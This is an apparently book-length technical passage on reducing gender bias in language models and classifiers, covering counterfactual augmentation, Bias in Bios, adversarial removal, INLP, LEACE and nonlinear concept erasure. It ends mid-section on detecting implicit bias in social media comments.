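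Changing the Spanish phrase "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) to the feminine means changing all three words, to "la ingeniera experta". In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Spanish text in which a program had swapped only the gendered nouns. The model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

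Their own method first analyses the sentence, recording each word's grammatical features and which word it depends on. The program then changes the gender of one noun and works out which other words have to change. For this step it scores every possible combination of features:

Pr(*m*) ∝ ∏ *φ*(*mᵢ*) · *ψ*(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*)

Here *mᵢ* is the features of word *i*, and the product runs over all pairs in which word *i* depends on word *j*. The factor *φ* is larger when a word keeps its old features, so the program changes as little as possible. The factor *ψ*, which the program learns from annotated text, is larger when two linked words agree. Once "ingeniera" is feminine, the best-scoring combination makes the article and the adjective feminine too. Another program then produces the new word forms.

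The method produced the correct form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun that the researchers had changed by hand. To measure stereotyping, the researchers compared the probabilities a language model assigned to the masculine and feminine versions of phrases such as "the good engineer". Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the difference shrank by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The method still works poorly when two nouns describe one person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make the engineer a woman and leave the writer a man, because it has no information that both nouns refer to the same person.

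### Penalising different answers to a pair

Augmentation puts both versions of a sentence into the training set, but the model never compares them. It could classify both correctly and still be far more confident about one. Counterfactual training adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that any difference between the two outputs counts as an error. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) introduced a version for text classifiers called counterfactual logit pairing, and *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) applied it with the loss

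*L* = Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *λ* Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)|

The first sum is the ordinary classification error. In the second, *x′* is the swapped version of *x*, and *g* is the classifier's raw score, or logit, before conversion to a probability. If a harmless comment scores −2.0 with "he" and −1.2 with "she", the classifier is right both times, but the difference still adds a penalty of 0.8*λ*. A larger *λ* forces the scores closer together but may reduce accuracy.

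Some sentences should get a different score when their gendered words are swapped. "Women lie about rape" repeats a stereotype that has no counterpart for men, so it can be reasonable for a hate-speech classifier to score "Men lie about rape" differently. Engineers therefore need to choose which pairs the penalty for unequal scores should cover.

Chat models pose an added difficulty because two answers can use different words and be equally good. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, worked with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, each labelled by whether the difference should affect the answer. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a second model called a reward model rates the answers, improved overall quality but widened the differences between groups. One remedy they tried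 penalises a model when the two prompts lead to different probabilities for the next word, but this also penalises harmless differences, such as the pronouns in the answer. They therefore developed an alternative that minimises ½(*μ* − *μ′*)², where *μ* and *μ′* are the average rewards for answers to each prompt.

This comparison is only as fair as the reward model, which gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a man. In the final version, a program swaps the gendered words in one of the answers so that the reward model can score both under the same prompt. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences without lowering the quality of the answers. However, equal rewards do not guarantee equal content, because a model that praised women for their warmth and men for their brilliance could earn the same reward for both.

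Paired answers can differ for reasons other than gender. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that swapping a patient's gender changed a model's answers to medical questions about 15% of the time, but concluded that most of these changes reflected a general sensitivity to wording, since a harmless paraphrase also changed answers. A tester needs to know how often harmless paraphrases change the answers before calling a difference biased.

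### Rewriting the swapped sentences

Swapping words from a list also produces implausible sentences, such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example from *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). Several researchers have therefore replaced the list with a model. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues used large language models to write test pairs that take account of grammar, context and subtle references to a group. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), Tokpo and Calders trained a generator to produce swapped sentences that could include words outside any fixed list.

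*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes Context-CDA, a method that keeps the list but has a larger model improve the result. The researchers first swapped the gendered words in a collection of news commentary. They then asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase each swapped sentence with more context, so that it resembled the text on which language models ordinarily train. To find confusing sentences, they sampled several rephrasings of each one, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how uncertain the smaller target model was between the meanings, a quantity called semantic entropy. They discarded the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy and trained the target model on the rest.

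They used two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both measure the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotypical text to one that contradicts the stereotype, so a score of 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one.

| Model and training | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
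|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA's main advantage is that it preserved most of the language ability that plain swapping damaged. It reduced bias only slightly more overall, and plain swapping did slightly better for GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs. The two methods performed about equally in a test that compared how accurately models classified the occupations of men and women. All the target models were small by current standards, with Llama-3.2-1B the largest. The larger model may also introduce stereotypes of its own, since it supplies the context added to a sentence about a woman or a man.

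### What a swap leaves in a reference letter

Swapping the gendered words turns "She was a delight to have in the lab" into "He was a delight to have in the lab". A language model trained on both versions is less likely to associate "delight" with women, which helps if the model will later write letters. The swap helps much less if the model will rank letters. Suppose past selectors preferred "brilliant" candidates to "delightful" ones. The swapped letter keeps the original decision as its correct answer, so the training set now contains two examples in which "delight" led to a rejection. Counterfactual training doesn't help either, because it penalizes a model for scoring the two versions differently, not for giving both the same low score.

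The sentence "Always cheerful, and a great help with organising the seminar" contains no gendered word, so *c*(*x*) = *x*. Augmentation adds an exact duplicate, and the penalty |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)| is zero whatever score the program gives.

To see what changes across a whole collection, imagine 100 letters for women and 100 for men. "Delight" appears in 30 of the women's letters and 10 of the men's. Of these 40 letters, 26 also praise the candidate's organising.

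| | Original letters | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with "delight" and "she" | 30 | 40 |
| Letters with "delight" and "he" | 10 | 40 |
| Letters with both "delight" and praise for organising | 26 of 200 (13%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

Swapping the gendered words balances the pronouns but does not change the link between "delight" and organising. A ranking program that has learned to mark down either kind of praise will still mark down more women than men, because the real letters it receives still use that praise more often for women.

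Swapping can weaken some indirect associations between words. Once "receptionist" and "softball" occur equally often near male and female words, their shared female associations no longer draw them together. Swapping preserves the connection if two words are close because they occur in the same passages or near the same neutral words. Zhao and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since a program needs such correlations to understand text. But a correlation such as the one between "delight" and organising can still indicate gender.

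Measurements on real embeddings fit this account. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering experiment and found that the most gendered words stayed in their old groups after plain swapping. When they swapped names as well, a score for how closely the groups matched gender fell by 49% on average. A classifier could still recover the original gender labels of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia embeddings.

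Real reference letters also contain such cues. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with codes and changed every male word to its female counterpart, then trained classifiers to predict the applicant's gender. The best accuracy was 68%, which is weak evidence on its own because always guessing "male" would have been right for 69% of the letters. Alexander and colleagues therefore put more weight on a score that counts both genders equally, and concluded that prediction was better than chance. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" pointed to women. When the researchers removed the most telling words and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell by at most 5.5%.

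A model could go further and rewrite "a delight to have in the lab" as "a brilliant researcher", but that makes a different claim about the candidate. The old answer *y* may then no longer be correct, and the method depends on *y* staying the same.

### Testing associations between neutral words

*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) introduces a coreference test with no gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, and both the occupation and the adjective are stereotypically female. In "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the doctor, which goes against the stereotype. The test has 4,096 sentences of each kind, with equal numbers of flattering and unflattering adjectives. Bias is measured as the difference in accuracy between the two kinds.

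Dawkins trained a newer coreference program with several kinds of embeddings, with and without swapped copies of its training text. One kind of embedding, INLP, comes from a method that removes one gender direction after another. Negative numbers in the table mean the program did better on sentences that contradict the stereotype.

| Embeddings | WinoBias gap | WinoBias gap, swapped text | SoWinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap, swapped text |
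|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe, reserved coordinate dropped | 2.3 | −7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN-Debias | 19.6 | −3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

With ordinary embeddings, swapping reduced the gap by almost two thirds, even though the test sentences contained no words to swap. The method can weaken indirect associations like the one between "nurse" and "beautiful", which had been connected partly through "she". Debiased embeddings without swapping were much less effective, and two of the four made the gap larger. RAN-Debias, which had almost closed the WinoBias gap in an older program, left a gap of 19.6 points in this one.

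Combining hard debiasing with swapping gave the smallest positive gap on WinoBias but the worst result on SoWinoBias, so an engineer who ran only WinoBias, the test with gendered pronouns, would have chosen badly. Dawkins does not know why swapping helps some embeddings and not others. Some of the remaining bias may have come from the contextual embeddings the program also used, since no one had debiased them and the swap covered only the coreference training text.

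SoWinoBias uses only stereotypically female adjectives, so a program that tended to link "they" to nurses and maids regardless of the adjective would also show a gap. Ruling this out would require sentences with neutral or stereotypically male adjectives.

### Collecting implicitly biased sentences for training

If swapping cannot alter a slanted sentence, engineers could collect many such sentences and train models on corrected versions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2021) took a step toward this in *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models*. They filtered 73,547 sentences for those in which a single gendered pronoun refers to a neutral noun and nothing else indicates gender, as in "The belly dancer dances on stage shaking her hips and body". This left 663 sentences, and at least three of four team members judged 602 of them biased.

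When the researchers hid the pronouns, one version of the language model BERT favoured a male word in 542 of the sentences, though usually by a small margin. Its average score on those sentences was 0.556, where 0.5 means no preference. The sentences are less implicit than the paper's title suggests, because each contains a gendered pronoun that an ordinary swap would change.

Ye and colleagues also described bias that depends on context, as in "Your sister could go to College, but would she get a degree?" Swapping the gendered words would only express the same doubt about a brother. The team had no pattern for finding such sentences, and left generating them automatically and testing the effect of training on them to future work.

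## Predicting occupations from biographies with names and pronouns removed

Engineers can delete gendered words instead of swapping them, so that a program isn't told whether a text is about a woman or a man. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested how well this works for inferring people's occupations from their web pages, which online recruiting software may have to do. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for English passages that open with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. This produced 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Most biographies call their subject "he" or "she", and the researchers used these pronouns as gender labels. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

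A program reads a biography without its opening sentence and has to predict the job title given in that sentence. If a biography begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" and goes on to mention her degree, patient support and diabetes, the program should answer "nurse". De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers. One used a list of the words that occur in the biography, another used the average of their word embeddings, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order.

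### The gap in true positive rates

The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier recognises as belonging to it. For gender *g* and occupation *y*,

TPR(*g*, *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = *y* | *G* = *g*, *Y* = *y*)

where *Y* is the person's real occupation, *Ŷ* is the predicted one and *G* is the person's gender. The gender gap for the occupation is

Gap(*y*) = TPR(female, *y*) − TPR(male, *y*)

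The word-list classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 such surgeons, the classifier would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it found, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a more male profession than the real one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds in which the people found in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority gender's share shrank further each time.

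The pattern for surgeons was typical. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers, so each tended to miss people of the rarer gender in an occupation. Some of this came directly from the pronouns. Removing first names and swapping the other gendered words on the researchers' list changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions. Of the female rappers whom the word-list classifier recognised only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models.

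### What the remaining words reveal

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted each subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but some were still very large. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only to 0.71–0.74.

The researchers measured how much the shortened biographies still revealed about gender by training classifiers to predict it. They used 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so that a classifier could not do well by guessing that nurses are women. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, while the classifier using the word list was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%.

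The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". These are explicit gender cues that the deletion list had missed, so the two accuracy figures overstate what implicit cues alone reveal. A longer list would remove these words, but the researchers also plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words was not feasible. They compare their deletions to the curtain that some orchestras use at auditions. The jury can still hear the players' shoes, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask the players to take their shoes off.

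Deleting names and pronouns also led the neural network classifier to give more weight to the word "women" for every occupation. When the researchers then tested it on complete biographies, it gave a lot of weight to "she", which had not appeared in its training data. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which already contained information about "she" from other text.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the biographies of men and women differ beyond such words. Men and women may describe themselves differently, or they may specialise in different things within an occupation. Specialisation is a confound. If female surgeons more often operated on children, for example, a classifier that had learned about surgeons mainly from men's biographies could fail to identify them as surgeons because of their specialty. The recruiter's list would be just as skewed, but even hiding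 gender perfectly would not necessarily correct it.

### Training against an adversary

Since the telltale words are too numerous to delete, researchers turned to the vectors that a model computes from the text. Adversarial training, which Kenna later applied to word embeddings, can also handle whole texts. An encoder turns the text into a vector for the task classifier, and the adversary tries to predict gender from the same vector. The encoder and the task classifier learn to minimise

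*L*(task) − *λ* *L*(adversary)

where each *L* measures a classifier's error and *λ* sets how much weight the adversary gets. The minus sign rewards the encoder for vectors that help with the task and mislead the adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an encoder's vectors still contain gender information when the adversary can no longer predict gender from them. They used tweets by 436 people, and the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. By the end of training, the adversary predicted the writer's gender correctly only about half the time, no better than chance. But a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's vectors was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% when the encoder was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed very little of the gender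 information.

The encoder had been trained against one adversary, which was itself still changing, so a new classifier could detect information that adversary had missed. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight *λ* and several adversaries at once. Each change reduced the leak somewhat, but none stopped it. A year later, Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier test and found the same kind of leftover information in debiased word embeddings.

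### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced adversarial training with a series of separate steps. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), modifies the vectors a trained model produces, without retraining the model.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It computes a weighted sum *w·x* of the numbers in a vector *x* and decides according to whether the result is above or below a threshold.
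2. Scale *w* to length 1 and multiply every vector by *P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ, where *I* is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. This subtracts the part of *x* that lies along *w*. Now *w·Px* = 0 for everyone, so the classifier gives every person the same answer.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It has to find gender in another direction, and the program removes that direction too.
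4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

The directions found in this way are all at right angles to each other, so a single matrix can do the work of all *n* rounds:

*P* = *I* − (*w*₁*w*₁ᵀ + *w*₂*w*₂ᵀ + … + *wₙwₙ*ᵀ)

With one round and *w*₁ equal to the gender direction *g*, this is the subtraction that hard debiasing performs on neutral words. INLP instead learns its directions from the data. A linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words by their GloVe embeddings with 100% accuracy. Removing ten learned directions reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%.

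For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues modified their method to train the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be undetectable in the vectors across the whole dataset but still detectable among nurses. They left the names and pronouns in the text. The table shows the effect on the occupation classifier for three kinds of input, including BERT vectors. It reports the gap as the root mean square over all 28 occupations (the square root of the average squared gap), where 0 means no gap.

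| Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for the two vector inputs while lowering accuracy by five or six points. It also did better than De-Arteaga and colleagues' method of deleting words. With averaged embeddings, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell to 0.425, compared with 0.71 after the deletions.

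The method has two weaknesses. It needed 300 rounds for BERT, whose vectors have only 768 dimensions, so it may have removed much besides gender. It also protects only against linear classifiers. In the experiment on word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, but a small neural network still identified a word's gender leaning 85.0% of the time.

### When a linear classifier must fail

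*LEACE* (2023) establishes exactly how much a linear method has to remove. It proves that linear classifiers cannot predict gender from the vectors if, and only if, the average vector for women equals the average vector for men. "Cannot predict" here means that no linear score *b* + *w·x* achieves a lower average loss than giving everybody the same score, whichever convex loss is used. A loss is convex, like the one logistic regression minimises, if the loss of an average score is never greater than the average of the separate losses.

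If the average vectors for women and men are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant score. Because the score is linear, the average of the women's scores is the score of their average vector. Because the loss is convex, giving every woman this average score cannot increase the total loss, and the same is true for the men. Since the two average vectors are equal, everyone now has the same score, and the loss is no higher than before. Conversely, the paper shows that if the averages differ, a linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant score on at least one common loss, the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

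To hide gender from linear classifiers, then, it is enough to remove one direction. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, does this while moving the vectors as little as possible:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, *Q* picks out the direction in which the rescaled averages for women and men differ, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Researchers later applied a closely related method, affine concept editing, to chat models that screen résumés.

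LEACE altered BERT vectors of the biographies so that logistic regression could predict gender from them no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, a smaller loss than with INLP.

The theorem does not rule out recovering gender with a nonlinear classifier. Suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves all four vectors unchanged. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so a classifier that can multiply the coordinates identifies everyone's gender.

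The linear rule "woman if the coordinates add up to more than 1" is right about three of the four people. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Logistic regression, which minimizes a convex loss, would give each person a 50% probability of being a woman if trained on the four points.

### Hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers

*LEACE* conjectured that hiding an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the vectors is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. Several researchers have since tried to get as close to that goal as possible.

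Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, made the two groups' whole distributions match, where LEACE matches only their averages. They define the similarity of two vectors as *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2*σ*²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The parameter *σ* sets how quickly it falls. The difference between the groups is then

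*D* = average *k*(woman, woman) + average *k*(man, man) − 2 × average *k*(woman, man)

where each average is over pairs drawn at random. *D* is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the four points it equals (1 − exp(−2/*σ*²))², which is above zero even though the averages coincide. The method searches for a projection onto fewer dimensions that makes *D* as small as possible. In the example, dropping either coordinate brings *D* to zero, because women and men then both have one point at 1 and one at −1. It also destroys whatever else that coordinate recorded. The number of dimensions to keep is up to the user, who can trade information for concealment.

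In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used strong nonlinear classifiers to test several earlier methods for removing gender information on the biographies. Even after the best of these methods, a classifier could predict gender 8 points better than chance from ordinary BERT vectors, and 14 points better when BERT had been trained further on occupations. Their own method, Obliviator, changes the vectors gradually. Each round trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the vectors and gender, then rearranges the encoder's output so that the information worth keeping is easier to find. Obliviator brought gender prediction close to chance, but occupation prediction also became less accurate.

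Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost with a different way of preserving information. An encoder compresses each vector *x* into a code *z*, and a decoder has to reconstruct *x* from *z* and the person's gender *c*. Training minimises

‖*x* − decoder(*z*, *c*)‖² + *λ* × dependence(*z*, *c*)

The decoder receives the gender separately, so the code does not need to contain it, and the second term penalises any gender information in the code. The first term makes the code keep everything else that the decoder needs. The table compares the two methods at settings where gender can be predicted about equally well. Always guessing "male" would be right for 53.7% of the biographies. Obliviator's figures are ranges because they cover versions with and without access to the occupation labels.

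| Source of the vectors | Gender still predicted | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The Llama result has the highest occupation accuracy, but a classifier could still predict gender nine points better than chance. The figures are somewhat better than a typical run would give, because they come from the best of five training runs. But the test for leftover gender information was demanding, because Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers, trained it three times for each run and counted its best result.

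### Why removing gender costs accuracy

Removing all information about gender makes some errors unavoidable when men and women are unevenly spread across occupations. For example, a group might contain 100 men, 20 of them surgeons, and 100 women, 5 of them surgeons. A program whose input contains no information about gender will, on average, label the same number of men and women as surgeons. If it labels 20 of each, at least 15 of the women are mislabeled. If it labels 5 of each, it misses at least 15 of the male surgeons. Any number in between also produces at least 15 mistakes. A program that made no mistakes would have to label more men than women as surgeons, so its output would be evidence of gender.

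Any feature in the vectors that separates surgeons from other people will be more common among men in this group, so a classifier can use it to guess gender. Erasing gender information completely therefore has to weaken that feature, even if this correlation is its only connection to gender.

Simai and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data. Each example had three hidden quantities and an attribute to erase, and the researchers controlled how strongly the attribute depended on one of the three. Their method reduced prediction of the attribute to chance at every setting. The two unrelated quantities survived almost intact. The related one became harder to recover as the dependence grew, though most of it remained when the dependence was moderate.

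The accuracy lost beyond the unavoidable minimum depends on the language model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator lost less accuracy with vectors from DeepSeek and Llama than with those from BERT. When it could use the occupation labels, it removed gender from the DeepSeek vectors with only a mild loss. They conclude that the loss largely reflects how a particular model has entangled gender with occupation, and is not necessarily inherent in the real-world link between them. This is convincing for the differences between models, since the biographies were the same each time, but the uneven numbers of men and women in each occupation still impose a minimum loss. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies in general terms how much information can survive perfect erasure. Its proposed method requires knowing the distribution of the vectors, which is hard to estimate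 from a small sample.

### Whether cleaner vectors lead to fairer decisions

Researchers have often removed bias from a model's representations, hoping that programs built on them would treat people more fairly. For word embeddings, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, had already cast doubt on this hope by comparing hundreds of trained models. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested it on a newer kind of language model, using the biographies for one of two tasks. Reducing bias in the model before training it on the task made little difference to how the finished classifier treated people. Biases in the task's training data explained the disparities better.

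Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, made models' decisions fairer during training on the task, then measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the models' vectors. This measure indicated successful debiasing better than an adapted version of the Word Embedding Association Test. It also revealed superficial debiasing in models whose decisions had improved but whose vectors still made gender easy to extract.

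Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022) compared five debiasing methods, including INLP and counterfactual data augmentation, in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*. Self-Debias was the most effective. It leaves the vectors unchanged and lowers the probability of words the model would favour if prompted to write something biased. Better scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs often came with worse language ability, so it was hard to tell whether a model had become less biased or just worse at telling likely sentences from unlikely ones. All three bias benchmarks tested the language model itself, so the ranking does not show which method would produce the fairest recruiting software.

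*LEACE* shows that an occupation classifier can recover gender bias from vectors even when no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than chance. Erasing gender information from the vectors reduced the gap between men and women in the occupation task from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered vectors raised its accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also widened the gap to 0.158, which reversed about two thirds of the reduction.

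The two measurements are compatible because they compare different groups. LEACE makes the averages equal for all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within one occupation. The example of the 200 people shows that the two aims conflict. If a linear score for "surgeon" averages *S* among surgeons and *N* among everyone else, regardless of gender, then it averages 0.20*S* + 0.80*N* for men and 0.05*S* + 0.95*N* for women. LEACE makes these averages equal, which requires *S* = *N*, but then the score no longer separates surgeons from other people. For the score to remain useful, men and women with the same occupation must get different scores on average.

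He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a task and an attribute each have two values and are correlated, a method that equalises the overall averages must either lose the linear information about the task or leave the attribute detectable among people with the same task label. Their experiments used images, and the leftover information appeared in all four models they tested on photographs of celebrities. The result also applies to the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), which extends LEACE to keep the covariance between the vectors and the task. Keeping that covariance helps accuracy, but under the conditions of the proof it leaves some of the attribute detectable within each task label.

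Complete nonlinear erasure does not guarantee equal treatment within an occupation either. In the example, a program that labelled ten men and ten women as surgeons could find all five female surgeons but only half of the male ones, reversing the original gap. Simai and colleagues therefore warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness. Akbari and colleagues did find fairer decisions after erasure, but they tested tweets labelled by dialect, as a stand-in for race, rather than the biographies.

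He and colleagues propose instead to equalise the averages separately within each task label. For the biographies, this would mean matching the average for female surgeons to that for male surgeons, and doing the same for nurses, much as Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to do by training on one occupation at a time. On chest X-rays, the method recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, and the attribute was about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as it was after LEACE. With biographies, a program could still infer that a nurse is probably a woman, because the method would remove only the information about gender in the vector that goes beyond what the occupation implies.

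## Finding gender bias in comments that contain no gendered words

The biography experiments showed that a classifier can often guess gender from text without names or pronouns. This ability is a problem in recruiting software, but Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, used it to detect bias in social media comments by testing whether a comment's wording reveals the gender of the person addressed. If women and men post similar things but receive different replies, the difference is evidence of bias, and a comment typical of the replies to women may be biased.

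Researchers more commonly have people label comments as biased or not, then train a classifier on the labels. Field and Tsvetkov doubt that such labels are reliable, because people are often unaware of their own biases. Ideas of what is acceptable also differ between cultures and settings, so labels from one website may not suit another. Their method doesn't need these labels, because the gender of each addressee is already on record. But it has to separate bias from the other reasons women and men receive different comments.

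### Why a plain classifier fails

The method is meant to test a counterfactual, whether a person would have received a different comment if their gender were different. A plain classifier that predicts gender from comments doesn't test this. In Field and Tsvetkov's example, the comment "UR hot!" is an unsolicited remark about someone's looks when it replies to "I love tennis!", but it answers a question when it replies to "Do I look ok?" If women ask that question more often than men, a classifier will learn to associate "hot" with women, even if commenters treat everyone who asks in the same way. The original post is then a confound, a factor that correlates with gender and also affects the comment.

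The Facebook data included 13.9 million replies to 412 members of the US Congress and 10.7 million to 105 other public figures, such as actresses and tennis players. Female politicians' posts contained "sexual" and "assault" more often, and male politicians' posts contained "Obamacare" and "Iran" more often, so replies would differ even if the commenters were unbiased. Addressees' other traits, such as their profession, can also correlate with gender. The collection has 184,000 comments to nine female tennis players and 29,000 to one male player, so "tennis" is a good predictor that the addressee is a woman. Some comments also contain explicit gender cues such as "Ma'am". Field and Tsvetkov used a separate control for each of these problems.

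### Matching the posts

For the original posts they used propensity matching, a technique from medical and social research for making two groups comparable. The propensity score of a post is the probability that a woman wrote it, given its text:

*e*(post) = P(author is a woman | text of the post)

A neural network estimates the score. A program then pairs each woman's post with the man's post whose score is closest, and discards posts with no partner within a distance *c*. The table shows this matching with invented scores and *c* = 0.05.

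| Post | Author | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love tennis!" | woman | 0.55 | kept |
| "Tennis is great" | man | 0.52 | kept |
| "Do I look ok?" | woman | 0.96 | discarded |
| "Congress must cut spending" | man | 0.15 | discarded |

If the first post has 40 comments and the second has 25, the program keeps a random 25 from the first and all 25 from the second. Two matched posts can be about different topics, as long as a woman is equally likely to have written either. Over many pairs, women's and men's posts have nearly the same spread of scores, so their content no longer explains much of the difference between the comments.

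Matching shrank the training set from 6.9 million comments to 256,000 for politicians, and from 4.2 million to 77,000 for public figures. But it made the posts more alike across genders. On a scale where 0 means no association with either gender, the scores of the two most gendered words in politicians' posts fell from 34.0 and 17.9 to 7.7 and 8.5.

### Hiding who the addressee is

Matching can't control for the addressee's other traits. For example, comments addressed to Elizabeth Warren may mention her name or her position as the senior senator from Massachusetts, which don't apply to any male senator. Field and Tsvetkov therefore trained their model against an adversary to remove whatever identifies the individual while keeping gender, whereas the adversary in the work on biographies helped to remove gender.

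The first step is to calculate, from the words *w*₁, *w*₂, … of a comment, how likely it is that the comment was meant for each person *k* in the training data:

p(*k* | comment) ∝ p(*k*) ∏ p(*wᵢ* | *k*)

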